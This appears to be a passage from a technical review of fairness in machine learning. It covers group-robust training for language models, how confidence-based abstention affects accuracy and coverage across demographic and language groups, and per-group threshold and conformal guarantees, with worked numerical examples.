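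Training a language model to minimise the average loss over everyone's preferences favours the largest group. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), Ramesh, Hu and colleagues instead minimise the average loss of the group where it is highest, updating the groups' weights much as group DRO does. They also put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can learn different answers for different groups. This makes the problem easier than it is for a chatbot that doesn't know who is asking and has to give everyone the same answer.

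Ramesh and colleagues also propose a compromise between worst-case and average loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\chi(\pi) = (1-\chi)\sum_{g=1}^{K} \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_{g} L_g(\pi)$$

Here L_g is the loss in group g, and the fixed weights μ_g define the average. Setting χ to 0 gives the average loss, and setting it to 1 gives the worst-group loss. With five equally weighted groups and χ = 0.5, every group gets at least 10% of the weight, and the worst group can get up to 60%.

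The parameter χ sets how much extra average loss to accept in exchange for a lower loss in the worst group. Suppose one model has losses of 0.4 and 0.8 in two equally weighted groups, and another has 0.7 in both. The first scores 0.6 + 0.2χ and the second 0.7, so the second has the lower, and therefore better, score only if χ is above 0.5. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose χ for a particular application.

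The first tests of the worst-case method used synthetic preferences from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, the method did slightly better than weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size. Its advantage was larger when one group's preferences were also harder to learn, which a correction for size can't address. But in some variants, the robust method overfitted when used with identity preference optimization (IPO), a squared-error loss, and had a higher worst-group reward error than ordinary IPO.

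In the test with real survey data, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, using answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to questions on subjects such as politics and religion. They compared ordinary IPO with the robust version. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between groups. It put more weight on two groups on which the model did badly before preference training. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so a shortage of examples would not explain the model's poor results there.

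This is direct but small-scale evidence of a worst-group gain. Ramesh and colleagues kept 10% of the data for testing, which left about 31 questions for China. With so few questions, the standard error of China's accuracy in a single run could be as large as nine percentage points.

Grouping by country also hides disagreement within each country. For each question, the preferred answer was the most popular one in that country, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. A 51% majority therefore produces the same preferred answer as a 99% majority. The method protects countries from being outvoted by other countries, but it doesn't protect minorities within a country.

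### Difficulty levels as groups

Panaganti and colleagues use groups that depend on the model itself. They train it by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. Their baseline, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem four times and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward r gets the score

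$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{s + \varepsilon}$$

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, and ε is a small constant. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

The researchers track pass@8 for each problem, which is how often at least one of eight attempts is right. They sort the problems into ten bins, from below 10% to at least 90%, and move a problem when its estimate clearly crosses a boundary. They then test two changes separately:

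- Prompt-GDRO multiplies the scores in each bin by a weight that rises with the bin's recent average loss. Averaging within bins stops a bin from gaining weight merely because it contains many problems.
- Rollout-GDRO varies the number of attempts per problem between 2 and 12, while keeping the average at four.

The second change is based on a standard result about sampling. If the learning signal from one attempt in bin b has variance v_b, the best number of attempts is proportional to √v_b. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, the best way to divide an average of four attempts is two for the first bin and six for the second.

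Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3-Base models of three sizes on about 14,100 problems. The table gives overall pass@8 and the average accuracy per attempt on two of the test sets. AIME, a competition for strong school students, is much harder than MATH 500.

| Model | Method | pass@8 | MATH 500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | GRPO | 50.7% | 50.6% | 5.4% |
| | Prompt-GDRO | 55.7% | 63.2% | 6.9% |
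| | Rollout-GDRO | 56.1% | 64.0% | 7.5% |
| 4B | GRPO | 56.3% | 72.1% | 11.3% |
| | Prompt-GDRO | 63.7% | 75.8% | 12.9% |
| | Rollout-GDRO | 62.3% | 75.2% | 14.0% |
| 8B | GRPO | 62.0% | 73.5% | 14.4% |
| | Prompt-GDRO | 67.6% | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| | Rollout-GDRO | 67.8% | 77.9% | 15.6% |

Prompt-GDRO raised pass@8 by an average of 10.6% relative to GRPO, and Rollout-GDRO raised it by 10.1%. These gains equal about five to seven percentage points. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which probably inflates them somewhat for all three methods. The AIME gains of 1.3 to 2.7 points are large relative to the low baselines, but amount to only one or two of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 exams.

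### A curriculum at the edge of ability

Prompt-GDRO moved weight towards bins 6 to 8, where pass@8 is between 60% and 90%. If attempts are independent, the model solves these problems on roughly 11% to 25% of single attempts. A strict worst-group method would instead concentrate on the problems that the model almost never solves. Early in training, Prompt-GDRO put more weight on problems that were easier for the model than the typical problem in the data. For the largest model, this later reversed slightly, as most problems became easy and the weight stayed on the harder ones that remained.

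The reinforcement-learning method helps explain this pattern. If the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, all four attempts fail 96% of the time, and multiplying their zero scores by a large weight has no effect. Extra attempts are more useful, since 12 attempts include at least one success 11% of the time.

The loss that sets the weights also differs from the failure rate. By the paper's formulas, it combines the attempts' scores with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The scores for each problem add up to zero, so before an update changes the model, only the penalty remains, however often the model solves the problem. The bin with the highest loss therefore need not be the one with the most failures.

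Rollout-GDRO also favoured problems within the model's reach. Panaganti and colleagues report that, for the 4B model at step 300, over 80% of the attempt budget went to bins holding under 20% of the problems. This figure probably compares attempts per problem across bins. It can't be a share of all attempts, because with a maximum of 12 attempts per problem and an average of four, a fifth of the problems can receive at most 60% of the total. The researchers estimate that this allocation reduced the noise in the training signal by 23% to 37% compared with giving every problem four attempts.

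Both methods thus act partly as a curriculum, concentrating training on what the model can learn at its current stage. That may be a better use of computing time than focusing on the worst bin, but the protection it gives differs from that of group DRO on Waterbirds, where even the rarest group has labelled examples to learn from.

### Measuring the hardest problems

Panaganti and colleagues report accuracy on whole test sets for their main experiments, not on the hardest bin. Their worst-group scores come from a smaller study of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH benchmark. Single-attempt accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. This shows that the reweighting can help a worst group, but the model trained with GRPO already solved about a third of the problems in this one.

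The average gains in the main experiments could have occurred without any progress on the hardest problems. If a model solves none of the hardest 45% of a test set before or after training, a nine-point gain on the rest still raises the overall score by about five points. At the end of the 1.7B model's Prompt-GDRO run, about 45% of the training problems were still in the lowest bin.

Accuracy in the lowest bin would not show whether the model had improved on hard problems, because problems leave that bin as the model learns to solve them. Pass@8 there stays below about 10% by definition. A fairer test would sort held-out problems once, by the starting model's success rate, and compare GRPO with the new methods on the same hardest tenth. GRPO is needed as a baseline because some problems would land in that tenth by chance and look easier when measured again, whatever the training method.

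## Experiments and theory on abstention across groups

A confidence threshold reduces the number of errors that reach users, but it may remove more errors from some groups than from others. Jones and colleagues tested this on five tasks with known shortcuts: CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CivilComments and CheXpert-device. In CivilComments, the shortcut was a mention of Christianity, which is associated with non-toxic comments in the training data. In CheXpert-device, it was a support device such as a chest tube. The device and fluid around the lung are either both present or both absent in 90% of the training X-rays. Patients with fluid but no device account for only 5,467 of the 112,100 training X-rays.

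### Accuracy on five datasets

The researchers trained ordinary ERM models and applied a single threshold to each model's confidence, without giving the model any group labels. For a two-way label, they defined confidence as

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability of the label that the model chose. Confidence is 0 when p is 50%, about 1.1 when it is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 99%.

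Average accuracy rose as coverage fell on all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst group, meaning the group with the lowest accuracy when the model answers everything, behaved differently:

- On CelebA it fell. In the worst group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.
- On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments it rose at some thresholds and fell at others, and the rises were mostly small.
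- On MultiNLI it rose slowly. Going from full to 50% coverage lifted the worst group from 65% to 75%, while the next worst went from 77% to 95%.

On MultiNLI, abstaining cut the worst group's error rate by less than a third and the next group's by more than three-quarters, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

Jones and colleagues found similar patterns when they instead measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats a prediction as confident if its probability hardly changes. The worst group did slightly worse with this measure.

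### The group-agnostic reference

If a model starts with more errors in one group, some gap between groups will usually remain after it abstains. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each classifier with a group-agnostic reference. At every threshold, the reference gives as many right answers and as many wrong answers as the classifier, but it draws them at random from all the right and wrong answers the classifier would give without abstaining.

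Suppose a model gets 900 cases right and 100 wrong, and a threshold keeps 450 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The reference then keeps half the right answers and a tenth of the wrong answers in every group. A group that started with 60 right and 40 wrong would be left with 30 right and 4 wrong, so its accuracy would rise from 60% to 88%.

Nobody could deploy this reference, since it requires knowing which answers are right. It is a modest standard of fairness, in which abstaining removes the same proportion of errors from every group. The real classifiers matched the reference's overall accuracy but fell well short of it in the worst group, so the shortfall came entirely from how the remaining errors were distributed across groups. Too many of the worst group's errors had confidence above the threshold, so the classifiers did not abstain on them.

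The researchers also computed a "Robin Hood" reference, which assigns the remaining correct answers to the worst groups first and the remaining errors to the best groups. Its worst-group accuracy was far higher than that of the group-agnostic reference, so much smaller gaps between groups were possible in principle at the same overall accuracy.

### Margins and the one-half rule

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A confident error has a large negative margin. At threshold τ, the model abstains on every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(x) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most x, the group's accuracy among the answered cases is

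$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

The numerator counts the confident right answers, and F(−τ) counts the confident errors.

Their main proposition covers symmetric margin distributions that are left-log-concave, meaning that log F is concave below the mean. Bell curves and equal mixtures of two bell curves with the same spread meet this condition. For such a distribution, raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily worsens it if it starts below 50%.

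The table shows three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 1, which corresponds to a predicted probability of about 88%.

| Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Cases answered correctly | Cases answered wrongly | Accuracy above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50.0% | 2.3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 18% |

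In the third group, most of the bell curve lies below zero, so the threshold mainly removes the model's low-confidence correct answers and leaves its high-confidence errors. If this group made up 10% of cases and the first group 90%, average accuracy would still rise from 79% to 90%.

The proof compares how quickly the two tails shrink. Accuracy rises with the threshold whenever the threshold removes a larger fraction of the remaining errors than of the remaining right answers:

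$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \ge \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

where f is the density of the margins. If the distribution is symmetric around μ, the right-hand side equals f/F at the point 2μ − τ. When μ is positive, that point lies to the right of −τ. Left-log-concavity means that f/F falls from left to right below the mean, so the inequality holds for every threshold above μ, and a short extra step covers the lower ones. The condition matters because some symmetric distributions violate it. If very large margins are common on both sides, accuracy can rise at first and then fall back towards 50%.

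The rule fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. It doesn't determine the outcome on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the worst groups started above 50% but had margins skewed towards confident errors. A second proposition covers skewed margins only when the skew reinforces the existing trend, and here it opposed that trend.

The CelebA reversal may also depend on how the ERM model was trained. Jones and colleagues used the settings from the original group DRO experiments, whereas Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM better and got worst-group accuracy well above 50%. If such a model's margins were roughly symmetric, the rule would predict that abstaining helps its worst group.

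### Beating the reference

Abstention can raise a group's accuracy but still leave it below what the group-agnostic reference would achieve. In the bell-curve example, suppose the group with a mean margin of 0.5 makes up 10% of cases and the group with a mean margin of 1 makes up the rest. The smaller group's accuracy rises from 69% to 82%, but it would rise to 89% under the reference.

When every group starts above 50%, Jones and colleagues prove that the worst group can match or beat the reference at all thresholds only if

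$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{1-A_{\text{others}}(0)}{1-A_{\text{worst}}(0)}$$

Here f(0) measures how common nearly undecided cases are in a group, and 1 − A(0) is the group's error rate at full coverage. If the error rate is 40% in the worst group and 5% elsewhere, nearly undecided cases must be at least eight times as common in the worst group. A larger initial gap in errors makes the condition harder to meet. In the bell-curve example, the left side is 0.69 and the right side is 0.51, so the condition fails. It also rarely held in the researchers' simulations with bell curves.

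If two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only by a shift, the worse group doesn't beat the reference at any threshold. CheXpert-device was close to this case. If the spreads also differ, the worse group can beat the reference only if its margins have the narrower spread. On Waterbirds, the worse group's spread was wider.

### Abstention after group DRO

This theory suggests reducing the accuracy gap between groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues did so with group DRO, and the resulting models had similar margin distributions across groups. Worst-group accuracy improved consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as under the reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

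A few other groups were exceptions. Accuracy dropped in two MultiNLI groups at about 20% average coverage, when the model was answering fewer than 1% of the cases in those groups. The researchers inspected the 20 examples from the two groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 had wrong labels, so errors in the test data explain much of the drop. Accuracy rose slowly in two CivilComments groups, but followed the usual pattern after the researchers removed comments on which the annotators had disagreed.

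The result links worst-group training to deference, but group DRO does not guarantee it. Group DRO does not directly constrain the shape of the margins, so a model could be equally accurate in two groups and still be more confident in its errors in one of them. It also does not fix every decision threshold. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the thresholds that turn chest X-ray scores into diagnoses, without an option to abstain. They found that group DRO alone did not eliminate missed diagnoses in rare subgroups.

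### Why recalibration is not enough

Rescaling an overconfident model's probabilities to match its observed accuracy can make its stated confidence more accurate. But if rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, a system that answers the 80% of cases with the highest confidence will answer the same cases as before and make the same errors in every group.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far classifiers fall short of a perfect ordering, which would put every right answer ahead of every wrong one. A model with 80% accuracy could then answer 80% of cases without an error. They attribute the shortfall to five sources:

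- noise in the outcome that no model can predict;
- a model too limited to learn the best decision rule;
- a confidence score that ranks cases badly;
- the small size of the sample used to set and test the threshold;
- optimization errors and changes in the data.

Order-preserving recalibration had little effect on the gap because it rarely changes the ranking. Scores that used richer features of the input or combined several models had a larger effect.

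Rabanser and Papernot study overall accuracy, but their analysis also clarifies the one-half rule. A group's accuracy doesn't have to fall as the threshold rises, even if it starts at 31%. If the model were more confident on every case it gets right than on any it gets wrong, it could answer 31% of the group's cases without an error. The rule describes what happens with the kinds of margins that ordinary training tends to produce, and a better confidence score could change those margins.

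### Selective regression

In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in models that predict a number. These models abstain when they estimate that the outcome has high variance. On a dataset of annual medical expenses with 662 women and 338 men, lowering coverage reduced the squared error for women but raised it for men.

Their toy example shows how this can happen even when the predictions are equally good for both groups. The outcome is the sum of two inputs plus noise. For 90% of people the noise grows with the second input, and for the other 10% it shrinks. The pooled variance estimate mostly reflects the majority. When the first input is 0.5 and the second is 0.1, the pooled variance is 0.077, but the minority's is 0.185. When the second input is 0.9, the pooled variance is 0.173 and the minority's is 0.065. With a strict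 limit on pooled variance, the model therefore answers the minority's noisiest cases and defers its most predictable ones.

Shah and colleagues propose monotonic selective risk, a requirement that no group's error rise as coverage falls. They prove that a model meets it if its internal representation gives the correct mean and variance for each group, not just for all groups pooled. A group's error at any variance limit is then the average of its estimated variances below that limit, which can't rise as the limit is lowered.

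They trained networks to approximate this property, using group labels in training only. The minority's error, averaged over all coverage levels, fell on all three datasets. On crime rates in US communities, for example, it fell from 0.0345 to 0.0296 for one type of network, while overall error rose from 0.0075 to 0.0079. Small samples limit the evidence. The test set for medical expenses had 200 people, only about a third of them men.

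### A replication with vision-language models

A direct replication appeared in November 2026. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION data, and SigLIP. The models received no further training on the task. In one test on Waterbirds, the descriptions named 200 bird species, which the researchers then pooled into waterbirds and landbirds. In a second test, the descriptions used only the labels "waterbird" and "landbird", which made the classifiers much less accurate.

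Confidence was the difference between the scores of the two labels. The table gives error rates at target coverages of 90%, 80% and 70%.

| Descriptions | Model | Worst-group error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | OpenAI CLIP | 30.6%, 28.1%, 24.0% | 12.6%, 9.8%, 6.9% |
| | LAION CLIP | 30.0%, 25.7%, 21.4% | 10.0%, 7.3%, 5.0% |
| | SigLIP | 6.7%, 5.3%, 3.5% | 2.8%, 1.5%, 0.7% |
| Two classes | OpenAI CLIP | 57.2%, 58.9%, 60.8% | 27.9%, 26.0%, 24.6% |
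| | LAION CLIP | 73.0%, 76.7%, 78.6% | 37.2%, 36.2%, 34.7% |
| | SigLIP | 51.2%, 52.3%, 52.7% | 14.6%, 12.2%, 10.3% |

Consistent with the one-half rule, abstaining reduced the worst group's error where it was below 50% and raised it where it was above 50%. SigLIP's rise of 1.5 points is small enough to be noise, but the rises for the other two models are larger. Overall error fell in all six cases.

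In five of the six cases where abstaining helped, the worst group's error at 80% coverage was still clearly higher than under the group-agnostic reference. For OpenAI's CLIP with species descriptions, it was 28.1% instead of 22.7%. But on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass, rock or dim light, no model did clearly worse than the reference in its worst context.

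Sahoo and colleagues traced part of the Waterbirds problem to the backgrounds. They pasted the same bird onto different scenes and found that switching between land and water changed the confidence score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching between two scenes of the same type.

An alternative score, which uses only the strength of the best match, made coverage more even across groups. With species descriptions and a target coverage of 80%, it cut the gap between overall coverage and that of the least-answered group from 13 to 22 points down to 4 to 6. It also raised overall error by about two points, with no clear change in the worst group's error. On NICO++, it raised error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Random noise can also even out coverage, so Sahoo and colleagues used a noisy version of the original score as a baseline. For OpenAI's CLIP on NICO++, the alternative score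 was no better than that baseline.

### Language models that defer

The best evidence on current commercial models concerns languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. These models give a probability for each option in a fixed list. They had to identify what a user wanted from a voice assistant, choosing from 59 options. The researchers sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages and deferred every answer with a probability below 90%.

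| | gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage: English, lowest language | 78%, 60% | 88%, 58% | 88%, 69% |
| Coverage: English, Swahili | 59%, 36% | 75%, 41% | 78%, 48% |
| Error among answered requests: English, highest language | 5.1%, 8.1% | 3.6%, 7.0% | 3.6%, 8.2% |
| Right answers deferred, as a share of all requests: English, Swahili | 22%, 32% | 16%, 33% | 13%, 24% |

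Here the threshold greatly narrowed the gaps in error. Without it, gpt-6-luna's error rate ranged from 22% in English to 40% in its least accurate language, and with it no language exceeded 8.1%. This fits the one-half rule, since accuracy without the threshold was well above 50% in every language. The gaps appeared in coverage instead, which was lower than in English for all 50 other languages on all three models.

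Lower accuracy explains only part of the coverage gap. Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version was 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more likely to clear the threshold. The direction of translation doesn't explain the gap. When native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and people translated them into English, the English versions cleared the threshold more often by 25 to 33 points. Machine-translating the non-English requests into English reduced the original gap to about one point.

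Abstention does not guarantee a low error rate among the cases a model answers. In a smaller test, Yao and colleagues gave gpt-6-luna sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI, in 15 languages. With the same threshold, its error rate among answered pairs reached 29% in Urdu.

There is good evidence that current commercial models have unequal coverage, but not that they show the CelebA reversal, in which a group's accuracy falls as the threshold rises. The clearest recent reversals come from CLIP models, which are smaller and older, and occurred only when the descriptions made those models poor classifiers. The rule is still a reason to check any group in which a current model is wrong more often than right.

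Unequal abstention can also reflect real differences in difficulty. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether a student will answer a mathematics question correctly. At 80% coverage, abstention rates were between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes this rise to older students getting harder questions.

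Many language models abstain by saying so in their answer rather than by using a separate threshold. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested this on 20 datasets with models such as GPT-4o and o1. The models abstained on nearly all of the unanswerable questions in some datasets and almost none in others, and larger models were not consistently better. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

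*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that a problem might be unsolvable, multilingual models, including Gemma-4-31B, flagged unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages. But they wrongly declined more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. Models adapted to French or Greek declined more often in that language, whether or not the problem had a solution.

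Training a model to abstain may not solve this. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the apparent benefit of such training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to decline. Jones and colleagues' group DRO result is consistent with this, since most of the improvement came from fixing the model before adding the threshold.

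### The cost of deferring

Most of these experiments measure the model's errors on the cases it answers, but not what happens to the cases it declines. For example, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) found that abstaining substantially reduced the errors of six language models on scientific questions, but its decision framework assigns abstention zero cost. Jones and colleagues left both the cost of abstaining and the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

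The outcome for a group depends on the errors of the person as well as those of the machine. If the machine answers a share c of the group's cases with error rate R, and the person handles the others with error rate H, the combined error rate is

$$E = cR + (1-c)H$$

gpt-6-luna answered 59% of requests in English and 36% in Swahili, with error rates of 5.1% and 5.8% on those answers. If reviewers made errors on 3% of deferred requests in both languages, the combined error rates would be 4.2% for English and 4.0% for Swahili, so Swahili speakers would do slightly better. If reviewers made errors on 20%, the rates would be 11.2% and 14.9%. Which group does better can therefore depend on the reviewers' error rate, even when the model and threshold stay the same.

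In practice, H is also likely to differ between groups. A company may have fewer reviewers who read Swahili, and a doctor may struggle with the same X-rays as the model. Reviewers may also be biased. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so deferring uncertain cases can amplify existing disparities. In the setup it analyzes, the reviewer doesn't see the model's prediction when the model abstains, so the decision depends entirely on the reviewer's judgment.

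Delay is a separate disadvantage of abstention. A Swahili speaker whose request goes to a person may wait longer even if the final answer is right. Yao and colleagues did not measure waiting times or the reviewers' decisions. For a patient with fluid around the lung, waiting for a radiologist is usually better than getting a confident wrong result, provided a radiologist is available soon enough for the patient to be treated in time.

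## Setting a deference threshold by the worst group

An operator can apply a limit on errors, α, to a system's answers in three ways. As before, R(t) is the error rate among the cases answered at confidence threshold t, and R_g(t) is that rate within group g.

- Pooled limit: use the lowest threshold at which R(t) ≤ α.
- One threshold for every group: use the lowest threshold at which R_g(t) ≤ α in all groups.
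- Separate thresholds: for each group, use the lowest threshold at which that group's own R_g(t) ≤ α.

The choice matters most when a rare group contains confident errors, as in these 10,000 cases:

| | High confidence | Middle confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 45 errors in 8,900 | 80 errors in 800 | 80 errors in 200 |
| Rare group | 30 errors in 60 | 5 errors in 25 | 5 errors in 15 |

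Suppose the limit on the pooled error rate is 1%. Answering the high and middle bands would give 160 errors in 9,785 cases, or 1.6%, so the system can answer only the high band. It then makes 75 errors in 8,960 answers (0.84%) and defers 1,040 cases. But the rare group's error rate among answered cases rises from 40% to 50%. Jones and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on CelebA.

With separate thresholds, the machine still answers cases in the common group's high band, where its error rate is 0.5%. No threshold brings the rare group's error rate under 1%, so all 100 of its cases go to people, bringing total deferrals to 1,100. A single threshold for every group has to meet the 1% limit for the rare group too, which requires deferring all 10,000 cases.

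The final result also depends on the reviewers. If they make errors on 3% of the cases they receive, the expected totals are:

| Rule | Cases deferred | Final errors, common group | Final errors, rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled limit | 1,040 | 75 | 31 |
| Separate thresholds | 1,100 | 75 | 3 |
| One threshold for every group | 10,000 | 297 | 3 |

Replacing the pooled limit with separate thresholds takes 60 more reviews and prevents 28 errors. Replacing the separate thresholds with one threshold for all groups takes another 8,900 reviews and adds 222 errors, because the reviewers are less accurate than the machine on the common group's easy cases.

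### Seeing the group in time

Separate thresholds require the system to identify a case's group before it decides, which is sometimes easy. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses false alarms in intensive care under a pooled limit. In 6% of evaluations, the patient's monitor had no usable pulse signal. With a 5% limit, the error rate was 7.5% in this group (16 of 213) and 2.9% where all the signals were present (180 of 6,133). The same alarms recur across the three test runs, so the counts overstate the evidence, but this group's error rate was higher in every run. The system could apply a separate threshold to these cases because a missing signal can be detected immediately.

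On benchmarks such as Waterbirds, an example's group would not be known when deciding whether to defer, because the groups depend on the correct label, which nobody knows until someone has answered the question.

A team could train a detector for the rare group and defer the cases it flags. Suppose the detector finds 54 of the 60 high-confidence rare cases, and its misses are independent of the classifier's errors. The classifier then answers six rare cases and gets three wrong. It makes a tenth as many errors in the group as before, but its error rate on the rare cases it answers is still 50%. The system therefore still breaks the 1% limit, which applies to the error rate among answered cases regardless of how many are answered.

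Improving the model avoids the problem. If retraining removed the 30 confident errors, the high band would meet the limit in both groups. One threshold would then be enough, with 1,040 deferrals, and nobody would need to identify the group.

### Proving that a small group meets the limit

The operator would still have to show that the retrained model is that good. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that n clean cases leave open at 95% confidence is therefore

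$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no errors in 60 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 cases without an error. At the proportions in the example, an operator would have to label about 50,000 random cases to find that many high-confidence cases from the rare group. If the model gets one of them wrong, the requirement rises to 473. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 right.

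*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes the usual procedure for limiting the error rate across all groups combined. It uses a calibration set to compute an upper bound on the true error rate at each candidate threshold, and accepts only thresholds whose bound is within the limit. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this separately for each group, and defers every case in a group if none of its thresholds passes. The guarantee applies to each group individually, so with 20 independent groups and 95% confidence in each, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit could be as high as 64%.

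Salem and colleagues want the limits to hold in all groups at once, so they divide the permitted chance of failure by the number of groups. With five groups, each group needs 99% confidence instead of 95%, which raises the number of clean cases needed to support a 1% limit from 299 to 459 per group.

Salem and colleagues arrange the groups in a tree, for example with all questions at the top and difficulty levels at the bottom. A question that fails its own group's threshold can still get an answer under a broader group's threshold. They calibrate the broader threshold only on cases that the narrower groups left unanswered. In the banded example, a pooled threshold calibrated on all cases passes at 0.84% and would let through the 60 high-confidence rare cases, half of which are wrong. When calibrated on the leftover cases, the threshold fails because the high band contains only those 60.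 This protection is incomplete because, if a group has no valid threshold of its own, the broader guarantee still averages its errors with those of any other leftover cases.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this method kept two of three language models within the limit in all 500 trials. However, the share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a pooled threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of those two models abstained on every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

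*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* shows how much a strict guarantee can reduce coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, and only 49% were correct. A pooled rule designed to keep the error rate among accepted fields below 10% on average accepted 32% of the fields, but it exceeded that limit in almost half of the random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for three groups, sorted by how well the receipt's text supported the extracted value, gave a high-confidence guarantee and accepted 17%. That guarantee treats fields as independent, but errors tend to occur together on the same receipt. Using receipts instead of fields as the unit of analysis reduced the accepted share to 6%. Part of the drop from 32% comes from a weaker confidence score rather than the stricter guarantee.

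Separate thresholds can also reduce deferrals. If the rare group in the example were ten times as large, with 300 errors in 600 high-confidence cases, the pooled error rate in the high band would be 3.6%. A pooled limit would then defer everything, whereas separate thresholds would leave 8,900 common cases with the machine. Similarly, when Sonnet read receipts, separate thresholds certified more fields than a pooled one. But the pooled threshold did better on document sets where the model was more accurate, and the advantage of separate thresholds did not recur when other models read the same receipts.

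### Conformal prediction within groups

Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee that the set of labels a system returns will contain the correct one in at least a share 1 − α of cases. The system can act when the set has exactly one label and defer otherwise. The standard method scores how implausible the correct label of each calibration case is under the model, then sets a cut-off so that slightly more than a share 1 − α of the scores fall below it. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is below the cut-off.

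Mondrian conformal prediction uses a separate cut-off for each group. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested it on 15 datasets with a rare class, such as fraudulent payments, treating the two classes as the groups. With a 90% target, standard prediction sets contained the correct label for only 30.5% of rare-class cases on average. Separate cut-offs raised this to 92.2%, but also raised the share of cases deferred from 12.5% to 38.3%. In the most extreme case, predicting air-pressure system failures in lorries, the rare-class figure rose from 0.8% to 89.8% for some models.

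The system doesn't need to know the class beforehand, because it checks each candidate label against that label's own cut-off. For groups that don't depend on the label, it must either know the group or accept every label that any group's cut-off would allow. Accepting all these labels is the conformal version of using one threshold for every group, and it also leads to more deferrals.

A conformal guarantee does not directly limit the error rate among answered cases. Suppose the sets miss the correct label in 1% of a group's cases, and only 10% of the group's sets contain a single label. If all the misses are in those single-label sets, 10% of the answers are wrong.

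Sample size is again a problem for small groups. With a 1% miss rate, the method needs at least 99 calibration cases from a group; otherwise, every prediction set contains all the labels. This is fewer than the 299 clean cases above, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound for the particular calibration set in use. Its error term is inversely proportional to the group's share of cases. For a group that makes up 1% of cases, with ten groups and 10,000 calibration cases, the simplest version gives an error term above 30, and anything above 1 is uninformative. The paper later sharpens the bound.

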